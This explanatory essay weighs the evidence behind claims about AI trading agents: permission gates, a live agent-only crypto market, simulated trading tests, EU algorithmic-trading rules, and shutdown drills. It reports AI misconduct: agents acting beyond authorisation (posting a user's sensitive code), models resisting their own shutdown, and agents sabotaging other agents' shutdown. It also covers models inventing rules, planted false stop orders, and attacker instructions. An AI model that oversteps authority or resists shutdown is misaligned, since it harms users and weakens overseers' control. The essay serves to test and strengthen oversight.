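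**Good intent.** If a gate did the blocking, the score is no evidence of good intent either, because it doesn't reflect what the agent tried to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when no gate blocks unauthorised actions. It gave four models 286 tasks, using three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user hadn't authorised. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

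A gate that blocked all these actions would have given the same agents a perfect score. The tasks grew out of documented cases of agents overstepping and put some pressure on the agent, so the 19.2% isn't a rate for everyday work. It doesn't measure malice either. The agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%). For the trading firm, a pass would be weak evidence of good intent if the logs showed that the model itself had declined the forbidden requests before the gate acted. Even then, the model might have been over-cautious or have recognised the test.

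**Resistance to unforeseen routes.** A pass gives a little support for this property if the test included actions that the rules don't mention. For example, the system refused Shajari's structured derivative even though no one had written a rule against it. But the support covers only routes that pass through the gate, not a forgotten password, a browser already logged in to the broker, or another agent with wider permissions. An agent could also do harm through a series of steps that are each permitted, and Shajari leaves harmful combinations of actions across several agents to future work.

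The source of an instruction can matter as much as the route. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a command to delete a user's record. The command's text is harmless in itself, so whether the command does harm depends on what authority the user granted and whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted document. If an attacker's document leads the trading agent to place a permitted order, a gate that checks only the share and the amount will let the order through.

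The firm's original 300 requests provide almost no evidence that the firm can stop work already under way. The fuller test provides a little, because it checks whether the gate rejects an old approval after the firm has reduced the agent's authority. If it does, orders still waiting at the gate should not go through. The result doesn't apply to orders the broker already has, or to an order sent just before the change. Revoking access is also only one part of stopping an agent.

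### When intent matters less

A defender of permissions might reply that the firm doesn't need to know the agent's intentions if the limits are tight enough. An agent with no way to move money can't steal it, even if it tries. Ng and colleagues make a similar point about structural controls such as sandboxes and resource quotas, which apply regardless of how the model behaves. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) goes further and calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem."

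The reply is correct if the worst thing the agent could do within its permissions is tolerable, every route to the outside world passes through the gate, and the agent can't change the rules or the information they depend on. An agent that can only place orders in a simulated account comes close to meeting these conditions, but one that trades a client's savings doesn't, because it can lose the client's money without breaking any rule.

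Intent also matters when the gate is imperfect, because a hostile agent will look for ways round it. Suppose an agent could lose the firm at most $5,000 a day within its permissions, but $2 million if it got round them. A perfect gate would limit the loss to $5,000 a day even if the agent were hostile. If a hostile agent had a 1% chance each day of getting round the gate, the expected loss could be about $25,000 a day. An agent that never looked for a way round would be much less likely to find one. The firm can't tell from its 300 refusals which case it is in, because they cover only requests like those in the test.

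Some limits are also hard to turn into rules. *MobileGrail* contrasts an instruction to "do what Ella tells you" with explicit permission to transfer money to Ella up to a stated amount. A gate can easily enforce the amount, but the broader instruction requires someone or something to judge what the user meant. If the model makes that judgment, its tendencies matter again. Asking the user may help. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of other runs. This doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, since the agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway.

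If the trading firm let its agent only propose trades, the agent's intent would matter much less. But a person would then have to review and place every order, and the firm would lose much of the benefit of using an agent to trade.

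## What live trading results show

The trading firm let its agent trade with real money for 21 days, and the agent gained 6%. Live trading has conditions that a sandbox usually lacks, such as real fees, rivals who react, and irreversible orders. It also produces a profit figure, which clients may find more persuasive than a count of refusals. But profit over three weeks is weak evidence of skill and even weaker evidence of control. Other parts of a live trading record can be much more informative.

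### A market where only agents trade

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger run of the same length in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded real ether (ETH, the Ethereum blockchain's currency) for 21 days. The researchers work for the operator, DX Research Group, so they have an interest in the results, but outsiders can check the trades on the public blockchain.

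Each user put ETH into a vault, an account from which only that user's agent could trade. Users set five sliders for trading activity, appetite for risky tokens, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also write instructions in plain language, pause the agent or withdraw unspent money, but they couldn't choose individual trades. About 12 to 15 times an hour, the harness sent the model the current market data, portfolio and settings, and the model had to reply with exactly one action: buy, sell or observe.

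All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B. They traded 12 memecoins (tokens whose price depends mostly on attention) and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade. The harness called the model 7.5 million times, which led to roughly 300,000 blockchain actions and about $20 million of trading.

### What the 99.9% counts

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid submitted transactions settled, meaning that the blockchain completed them. The percentage covers only orders that the harness could read, that passed its checks on matters such as balances and permitted tokens, and that it then submitted. They separately count malformed outputs and orders that the harness rejected.

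Suppose, for example, that agents try to place 1,000 orders. The harness can't read 100 of them and rejects another 200 for breaking a limit. It submits the remaining 700, and 699 settle. The settlement rate is 99.9%, although only about 70% of the attempted orders went through. Quoting 99.9% as the share of sound decisions would be overclaiming, but Barton and colleagues don't do this, and they state the denominator.

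The paper also reports a 99.9% success rate from an internal test of whether models could construct a correct token swap. One Claude model succeeded in 87% of cases in May 2025, and a newer one in 96% in March 2026. Adding a harness like DX Terminal Pro's raised the rate to 99.9%. This test took place outside the live market, so it can't confirm the separate 99.9% figure for live settlement.

### Bad decisions that would have settled

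An order that the harness accepts can still be a mistake. Before launch, the team revised the agents' prompt 24 times in about three weeks, using test agents and 3,000 replayed market situations. Many of the problems they found involved decisions that the harness would have accepted.

The most striking problem was that the model invented rules. In 57% of sell decisions in the affected tests, it cited a nonexistent rule in its written reasoning, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The share fell to 3% after the team removed law-like wording from the prompt, told the model that its earlier decisions were not precedents, and forbade it to make up rules. The settlement rate would not have revealed the problem, because a sale based on an invented rule settles just as well as any other.

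Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Moving one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of reasoning that mentioned the fee from 3% to 74%. In some tests, agents gave fees so much weight that they declined to trade, and fees drove 32.5% of their decisions to observe. Putting the fee next to the much larger daily price movements brought that share below 10%. In another version, suggesting minimum rates for observing made agents on the highest activity setting trade less often (8.3% of the time) than agents on the middle setting (10.7%).

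These figures, including the 3% rate of invented rules, come from tests before launch, not from the live run. The team also relied on another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify 4,900 samples of reasoning. A model's written reasoning may differ from what caused its decision, although the team also checked the labels against trading behaviour.

### Thousands of agents selling together

The team left the prompt and harness unchanged during the live run. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. The agents couldn't message each other, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that the next agent saw.

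The vaults also sold together. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, about 185 a day, where a cascade is at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. The largest had 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds. The paper doesn't isolate a cause. Human speculators also follow the crowd, but the shared model, prompt and market data probably made the herding worse.

The paper also reports that agents made 92.9% of their trades in five-minute periods when other agents were trading the same token in the opposite direction. This doesn't show that buying and selling were balanced, because a period with a single purchase among hundreds of sales would count.

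Every order in a cascade could have been within its agent's permissions, so neither a permissions test nor a trial of a single agent would have revealed the problem.

### Which claims the run supports

Barton and colleagues limit their conclusions to one trading venue, one market structure, one family of models, a fixed set of actions and one 21-day event. They mention internal work in other markets but leave its evaluation for later, and they don't claim that the agents are safe in general. Within these limits, the run gives good support to two claims:

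- **Valid orders settled reliably.** The figure comes from a large number of real transactions, and the claim is about the same thing the team measured.
- **User settings shaped the agents' behaviour.** Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of calls, compared with 16.8% on the highest. The trade-size slider moved typical spending from about 2% of available ETH to about 95%. Users chose their own settings, so differences between users might explain part of this. But the team had also tested prompts at each slider level before launch, which makes it likely that the settings themselves had an effect. The sliders for holding style and diversification worked less cleanly.

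Four other claims would need different evidence:

- **The agents will make money.** Among 87 owners who never used the chat feature but actively used the other controls, 41% finished with a profit. This was the highest rate in any active group, so most owners in every such group failed to make one. Users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, were profitable 4.2 times as often as users who simply asked the agent to do well. Barton and colleagues call these results observational, because nobody assigned users to groups at random.
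- **The agents keep markets stable.** The cascades are evidence against this claim in the market studied, and a market of 12 memecoins is a poor guide to larger ones.
- **The agents resist attack.** The paper reports no trials in which attackers planted instructions or tried to get round the checks. The trading software had no power to withdraw users' money, an example of least privilege, but that limits the damage an attack could do and doesn't measure how often one would succeed.
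- **The agents stop reliably.** Users could pause an agent or sell everything in an emergency, but the paper gives no measurements of how quickly or completely these controls worked.

### Why a 6% gain is weak evidence of skill

The firm might accept all this and still argue that its own 6% gain shows a competent agent. Its difficulty is that returns vary from day to day, even if the agent's skill doesn't change. Suppose that the standard deviation of the agent's daily returns is 4 percentage points and that each day is independent of the others. Variances add over time, so the standard error of the 21-day return is

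$$SE = 4\% \times \sqrt{21} \approx 18.3\%$$

A gain of 6% is about a third of one standard deviation of the 21-day return. An agent with no skill, whose average return was zero, would gain at least 6% about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's underlying 21-day return runs from roughly −30% to +42%. If the agent kept up the same average daily gain, the firm would need about 750 trading days, or three years, of results to rule out an average return of zero at the 95% level.

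The 4% daily standard deviation is an assumption, and the same gain from a steadier strategy would be better evidence of skill. With a daily standard deviation of 1%, the standard error would be 4.6 points. An agent without skill would still gain at least 6% about one time in ten, so a gain of that size would not be strong evidence.

A firm can also report more than the raw return. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, finds that evaluations often fall short of trading standards. It recommends reporting trading costs, the largest fall from a peak (the drawdown), comparisons with simple strategies, and the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by volatility. If the market rose 8% in the same three weeks, for example, a comparison would show that a client would have done better by buying an index fund. The Sharpe ratio adjusts for volatility, but it is still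 imprecise when the record is short. On the assumptions above, and ignoring interest on cash, the agent's annual ratio would be about 1.1, with a standard error of about 3.5.

Some published evidence is much weaker than this. Bloomberg Law's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) opens with a software engineer whose bot, in its first week, avoided an estimated $10,000 loss by not buying into a surge in Nvidia's share price. That one decision is little evidence of skill, because a coin toss would have produced it half the time.

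### The best of many strategies

The standard error also applies only if the firm tried one strategy and reported the result. Suppose it ran 20 versions of the agent, none with any skill, and showed clients only the best. If their returns were independent and each had a standard error of 18.3 points, the best would gain about 34% on average, and at least one would almost certainly beat 6%.

Versions of one agent would often make similar trades, which reduces the effect. But the firm still can't interpret its best result without knowing how many versions it tried. Barton and colleagues cite research showing that selection undermines the reliability of backtests, which simulate trades on past prices. Live trading removes some of a backtest's defects, such as imaginary prices and missing fees, but a live result can also be the best of many. The firm would do better to choose a version first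 and judge it only on returns from a later period.

### When profit comes from danger

Profit can also be misleading. An agent might earn 0.3% on most days but have a 1% chance each day of losing half the money. It would lose about 0.2% a day on average, yet it would have an 81% chance of getting through 21 days without the large loss. In that case, it would show a gain of about 6.5% with hardly any visible volatility, and its record would look better than that of a careful agent with ups and downs.

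A claim about skill may be wrong because the trading record is too short to include a loss, but a longer record would eventually reveal it. A safety claim has a further problem, because the agent earns its profit by risking that loss. If the firm keeps whichever version of the agent earns most, it may select versions that borrow more, put more money into one share or break their limits when doing so is profitable. A safety claim should count a broken position limit against the agent, even if the agent made money that day.

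### Testing how the agent trades

Profit doesn't show whether an agent trades properly, so the firm needs to examine its orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated stock market built for this purpose. It separates gates, which can reject an order in advance, from detectors, which check orders afterwards and flag suspicious patterns.

The researchers ran 1,680 sessions, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each 12-minute session, the agent made decisions every 60 seconds. Its task was either to buy a set quantity cheaply or to act as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time. Some agents received a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

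Every alert occurred in the market-making task and was a self-match, in which an agent's new order trades with one of its own earlier orders. Such trades can make a market look busier than it is. The table compares sessions without a gate to sessions with the strictest gate in the study. Fills are the average quantity the agent traded on both sides, measured in lots.

| Model and instructions | Sessions with an alert, no gate | Sessions with an alert, gate on | Fills, no gate | Fills, gate on |
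|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The gate rejects any order that would trade with one of the agent's own, so the zeros are not evidence that the models behaved better. The gate rejected 16 such orders from Sonnet. A firm that looked only at the alerts would miss these attempts, which appear in the log of rejected orders.

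Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for another alert, which fires when an account's orders on one side of the market add up to at least $k$ times the normal quantity on offer. The gate caps the total at $m$ times that quantity. If $m < k$, the alert can never fire on orders the gate accepts. In the study, $m$ was 2 and $k$ was 3, so it was certain before any agent traded that there would be no alerts.

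The gate also reduced Sonnet's fills by about 15%. Most of its 89 rejections had nothing to do with self-matching. In 63 cases, Sonnet had offered to trade at too many different prices at once. The reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate without a detectable loss of fills, but it made Haiku trade less with no detectable benefit.

The study covers only two models from one developer and one wording of each prompt, and 7% to 8% of the sessions were incomplete. All the trading was simulated, and Nandi and colleagues state that their experiments don't establish legal compliance. An automated search found trading patterns that their conduct rules missed, so whether an agent triggers alerts depends on the rules as well as on its behavior.

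### Testing the process apart from the returns

A trading program can also make money in a backtest while following a different rule from the one requested, or by using prices that nobody could have known at the time. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores reliability separately from returns. Its system, QuantHarness, guides a model from a plain-language request to a tested trading strategy.

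The benchmark used to test QuantHarness has 97 tasks involving Chinese shares. To pass, a strategy must run and meet the requirements in the request, and the run must produce evidence that it met them. Its returns don't affect the score. QuantHarness passed 90.72% of the tasks, while four other systems passed between 74.23% and 84.54%. One of these, Aider, produced strategies that ran successfully in 94.85% of tasks but passed only 79.38%. Some QuantHarness strategies also ran but didn't pass. One was supposed to hold cash if no share met its conditions. The code contained that rule, but the run didn't provide evidence that it worked.

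Mao and colleagues also tested three boundaries inside QuantHarness by switching each one on and off in 30 tasks. The boundaries control what information the model receives, which tools it can use, and which results later stages may rely on. In ordinary runs, the information boundary seemed to matter little: 25 first attempts succeeded with it and 23 without it. The researchers then created chances for each boundary to fail:

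- They mixed outdated and rejected decisions into the model's information. It used invalid information in 11 of 30 runs without the boundary and in none with it.
- They gave the model a reason to build a dataset before it had approval. It tried to do so in 22 of 30 runs. The tool boundary blocked all 22 attempts, and all 22 went through when it was off.
- They replaced a strategy after its approval in 14 runs. The boundary caught every replacement, while all 14 got through without it. With so few trials, the zero-failure bound still allows a miss rate of up to 19%.

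Ordinary runs, even profitable ones, might never have tested these boundaries. The experiment works like planting faults to check a permissions test or a stop switch. Its main limits are that one model, GPT-5.5, wrote all the strategies and that the QuantHarness team also assembled the benchmark. The study shows that the boundaries stop particular errors in developing a strategy, but it doesn't test how an agent behaves once it trades live.

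### Separate duties in EU law

European regulators already treat these properties separately for firms that trade by algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out what investment firms must test, limit and monitor. Its introduction states, "Different types of risks should be addressed by different types of controls." The table lists some of these duties beside the invented firm's record.

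| Duty | What the regulation requires | What the trading firm has |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests (Article 6) | Before deployment or a material update, check that the algorithm works properly with the trading venue's systems and data | 21 days of live orders, which came after deployment |
| Stress tests (Article 10) | Each year, test at twice the highest message traffic and trading volume of the past six months | Nothing |
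| Kill functionality (Article 12) | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all venues | One drill in which the agent stopped, with no check on its open orders |
| Surveillance (Article 13) | Monitor all trading for signs of market manipulation | Nothing |
| Pre-trade controls (Article 15) | Limit the price, value and size of orders, and the number of messages | 300 refusals, for the kinds of order tested |

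The 6% gain doesn't help with any of them, and a long live record can't replace the tests either. Article 7 requires firms to test for unintended behaviour, and for performance under stress, in an environment separate from live trading. Article 8 requires a firm to set limits before it goes live, such as on the number of orders and the size of its positions. Article 5 requires further tests after any substantial change to the system.

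The regulation predates trading agents built on language models. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the text doesn't mention AI explicitly, but that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. ESMA (2026) set out this expectation in a non-binding briefing, published in February to make national supervision more consistent.

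The regulation also sets separate requirements for different parts of stopping an algorithm. Article 12 requires cancelling unexecuted orders, but this doesn't undo trades that have already gone through. Article 14 therefore requires arrangements for managing the remaining positions and for shutting an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market.

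## What a shutdown drill shows

In the trading firm's one shutdown drill, the agent stopped within 40 seconds. The firm logged only "agent stopped", which leaves it unclear what had stopped, and the supervisor may have seen no more than a closing message from the agent. One successful drill also puts almost no limit on the failure rate. More drills would help estimate that rate, but repeating the same drill with the same log entry would not clarify what had stopped.

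### Five meanings of "it shut down"

People use the phrase for at least five claims:

1. The mechanism works. Operating the switch ends the agent's process, whatever the model writes.
2. The model complies. When an authorised person tells it to stop, it gives up the task. This is shutdown compliance, which is a propensity.
3. Everything the agent set going has ended too. No other agent is carrying on its work, no job is waiting to start, and none of its passwords still opens an account.
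4. Someone with the authority to stop the agent will notice the trouble and give the order in time.
5. The service can recover safely. Someone looks after the clients' open positions while the agent is off, and restarting it doesn't restart the fault.

In a drill, the firm can easily confuse the effect of the shutdown mechanism with the model's compliance. If the supervisor types "stop" and cuts off the agent's process a few seconds later, the agent halts whether or not the model obeyed. The firm could separate the two in a sandbox by running the drill once with the switch disconnected, to test compliance, and once without sending the model any message, to test the mechanism.

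### Checking for leftovers

Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", which mostly tests whether a shutdown is complete. An organisation orders an agent to stand down, then checks that the agent can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. Homeland Security Newswire recommends running the drill before giving agents any access to the organisation's systems, and while the agents are working as a team.

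In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026), a researcher at Australia's science agency CSIRO, describes how such a check could work. The design is for environments where evaluators test advanced agents, but much of it would suit a working system. An agent may have launched a program that runs by itself, handed work to another agent, scheduled an action for later, or saved instructions that another agent will read. Stopping the agent can even trigger a new action, for example if a program begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent.

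Lu therefore uses two components. A shutdown controller works from a record of everything each agent has started or delegated. The agents can't alter this record. The controller cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules, revokes access and removes saved instructions that could restart the work. An independent verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. In an emergency, the verifier runs after the shutdown so that checking doesn't delay it.

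The trading firm could run such a drill on a copy of its system with a simulated broker:

1. Have the agent start work that could outlast it, such as an order in a queue, a research task for a second agent and a sale scheduled for the next morning.
2. List all this work, and every password in use, in a record that neither agent can edit.
3. Give the order to stop while both agents are busy, at a moment they can't predict.
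4. Run the shutdown controller.
5. Have a separate program look for anything still running or waiting, and try each old password.
6. Keep watching until after the time of the scheduled sale.

The testers should also leave one password active on purpose. If the verifier misses it, its report that the other passwords are inactive is weak evidence.

Lu points out that a successful check confirms only the conditions checked. If the controller and the verifier rely on the same list, both will miss any task that isn't on it, so the verifier should inspect the machines and accounts directly. If records are incomplete, the controller may also have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks.

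Shutting down an agent also may not undo what it has already done outside the system, so the firm needs a separate way to cancel orders at the broker, as under EU trading rules.

### Does the model obey?

The best-known experiment on shutdown compliance is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs when it was.

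*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later, larger study by Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each was told that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

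One reading is that these models have something like a survival drive. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals might learn to protect itself. The other reading is that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had a task to finish and a warning that shutdown would interrupt it, and they may have given the task priority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested the ambiguity reading by telling three leading models explicitly that they could comply by continuing to request problems. The resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. This is evidence against the survival reading, because a model trying to survive should have resisted more.

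However, Schlatter and colleagues had also tried clearer instructions. Asking the models to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others. Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some leading systems and situations. Thorstad replies that most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of 13, on a single task where nothing harmful was at stake, and that the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

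Ambiguity seems to explain more of these results than a survival drive does, though perhaps not all of Grok 4's. An agent that keeps selling because it misread the order does the trading firm as much immediate damage as one that defied it, but the cause affects what a passed drill shows. If ambiguity is the whole problem, passing a drill with a clearly worded order is good evidence that the agent will obey other equally clear orders. A survival drive, however, could reappear in conditions that nobody had drilled.

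### Stop orders that an agent can check

An agent may also doubt whether a stop order is genuine. If the order appears in a document the agent is reading, an attacker may have put it there, and the agent should probably ignore it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) let the agent check. They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at a chosen point, insert an order to stop, and ask a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the harness to verify the order's digital signature.

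The drill tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are benchmarks of programming and command-line work, and SWE-chat is a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Each task had six versions of the order and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These averages hide large differences. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. A company that drilled Qwen only on SWE-bench would have missed its much higher failure rate on Terminal-Bench.

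Even a 1.4% chance that an agent won't stop when told to matters for a company with many agents. If the company told 200 agents to stop, and each independently had that chance of continuing, an average of about three would carry on. The chance that all 200 would stop is only about 6%. The company would need a switch that works without the agents' cooperation.

The wording and timing of the order also affected compliance. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of orders that simply told it to stop. Across all seven models, a notice that the team had cancelled the task caused the least non-compliance in every setting. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, partly because models kept going to finish work that was almost done. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked around the middle of a session. The trading firm should therefore vary the wording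 and timing of the orders in its drills.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier given the same orders as plain text, with no signature and no way to verify them. In a separate test, they planted false stop orders in files and query results that the models read. The correct response to these was to keep working. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Didn't comply with a genuine order, signature check available | Didn't comply with a genuine order, no check | Stopped for a planted order, no check |
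|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A drill with only genuine stop orders can't show whether a good score partly reflects gullibility. Gemini complied with 96% of genuine orders but also stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones. The trading firm's 300 refusals have a similar weakness. The firm should include some false stop orders in its drills, because an attacker who can halt the agent at will could leave clients' positions unmanaged.

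The lower rates with a signature check suggest that doubt about the sender caused much of the non-compliance, although the two sets of runs also differed in other ways, such as the number of interruption points. Such doubt doesn't explain all of it, because on SWE-chat roughly 180 of 21,000 responses were non-compliant after the harness had confirmed the signature. These made up 60.8% of the non-compliant responses. The stated reasons were often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Self-preservation wasn't among the main ones, though a stated reason may not be the real cause.

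The scoring accounts for some of the failures too. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers labelled, the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for a delay but chose "postpone", possibly only because it misunderstood the options.

ShutdownMod measures only compliance. It counted a model as having stopped if the model chose "stop", and in the two benchmark settings the harness never carried out the models' commands, so the commands could not have left anything running. ShutdownMod's advantage over a staged drill is its realism. Outside judges found the tests built from developers' real conversations much harder to recognise as tests than those built from benchmark tasks.

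### Leaving another agent's shutdown alone

In ShutdownMod, each model received an order about its own work. A company with several agents also needs to know whether one agent will interfere with another's shutdown. Knecht and colleagues (2026), at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, tested this with 17 models. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

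The researchers asked the agents only to explore their surroundings, so a shutdown wouldn't interrupt a task. This removed the conflict between task and shutdown that complicated Palisade's results. Agents interfered with the shutdown more often when more of them took part and when the shutdown seemed more final. Forbidding interference made it less common but didn't eliminate it. Interference was also less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger.

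Interference fell considerably when the environment presented shutdown as routine, so a drill that everyone treats as routine may pass many agents that would interfere in an emergency. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped interference almost completely, so ordinary working agents may interfere much less often than 38.3% of the time. But the rate rose again when the task triggered the shutdown, so an agent whose job includes shutting down other agents could be more of a concern.

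Newspaper coverage of the study shows how easily one property can be mistaken for another. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) interviews a researcher whose team worked on the study. Its headline says that agents sabotage "their own" shutdown, and its summary says that 38% of agents do so. According to etailment, agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38% of runs.

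An agent's acceptance of its own shutdown may be only weak evidence that it would leave another agent's shutdown alone. No study described here measured both behaviors in the same models under the same conditions, but the two sets of rates can illustrate the problem. Suppose that 383 of 1,000 agents would interfere with a colleague's shutdown and 19 would refuse their own (1.9% is the average of the three ShutdownMod rates). Even if all 19 were among the 383, the other 364 would still pass a drill of their own shutdown. Because nearly every agent would pass, passing would raise the probability that an agent leaves its colleagues' shutdowns alone from 62% to 63% at most.

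Theory also gives a reason for caution. The "off-switch game" is a mathematical model in which an agent that is unsure what a person wants has good reason to let that person switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, extends the model to several agents and finds that agents that accept human control individually can resist it as a group once they account for one another's behaviour.

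Researchers disagree about why agents protect one another. In an earlier study, University of California researchers suggested that models may be copying human patterns of protecting others, or may be generally averse to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Critics think this reads too much into the behaviour. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute prefers the view that "models are just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better (Axios, *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026).

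The trading firm doesn't have to settle this. It can run the drill with its agents working together, shut down one of them, and watch what the others do. It can also put the switch where no agent can reach it. Knecht and colleagues' results would then still be evidence about what agents try to do, but those attempts would be much less of a threat to the shutdown mechanism.

### Who gives the order, and when

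In most drills, someone has already decided to stop the agent before the test begins. In a real emergency, a person has to notice the problem, work out what is causing it, and have the authority to act. The total time is

$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}$$

and the trading firm has measured only the last part. If its staff took 25 minutes to notice a fault and 10 to get approval, the 40 seconds would be about 2% of the total.

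Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that lawmakers pay too much attention to the switch and too little to the people and rules around it. He gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got his shirt caught in the steps. For more than 20 minutes, riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. An inspection of the button would not have revealed that riders might fail to press it.

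The people who could shut down an AI agent may not know that they need to. When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reported incidents to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis involved no stop. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly the legal or institutional authority to intervene in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly the technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or AI agents.

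The 80% is not a failure rate for switches, because reported incidents may leave out systems that someone stopped in time. The coding also relied on language models. But the results suggest that firms with AI agents should prioritize the mechanism, since the agent cases fell short there most often.

The law gives little guidance on how to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve, or when the system may resume.

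A bill in the US Congress would fill part of this gap. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it covers systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year. It would not cover the trading firm, but it might cover the firm's model supplier.

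Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after an incident such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The response would have to be proportionate, so an order might begin by restricting access or disabling one capability. The company would carry out the order "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had done so, and officials could then check by audit or inspection. These provisions cover authority and independent verification, which a company's own drill usually leaves out. However, the checks that Anadolu Agency describes would come after an emergency order, too late to prevent the damage from a faulty switch.

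The bill had made little progress by mid-September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills still under consideration and reported that the House had one more week to act before recessing until after the midterm elections.

A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. The objection stopped only the fast track, though Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes it as the Senate blocking the bill. Paul argued that such an open-ended requirement could cover ordinary medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first.

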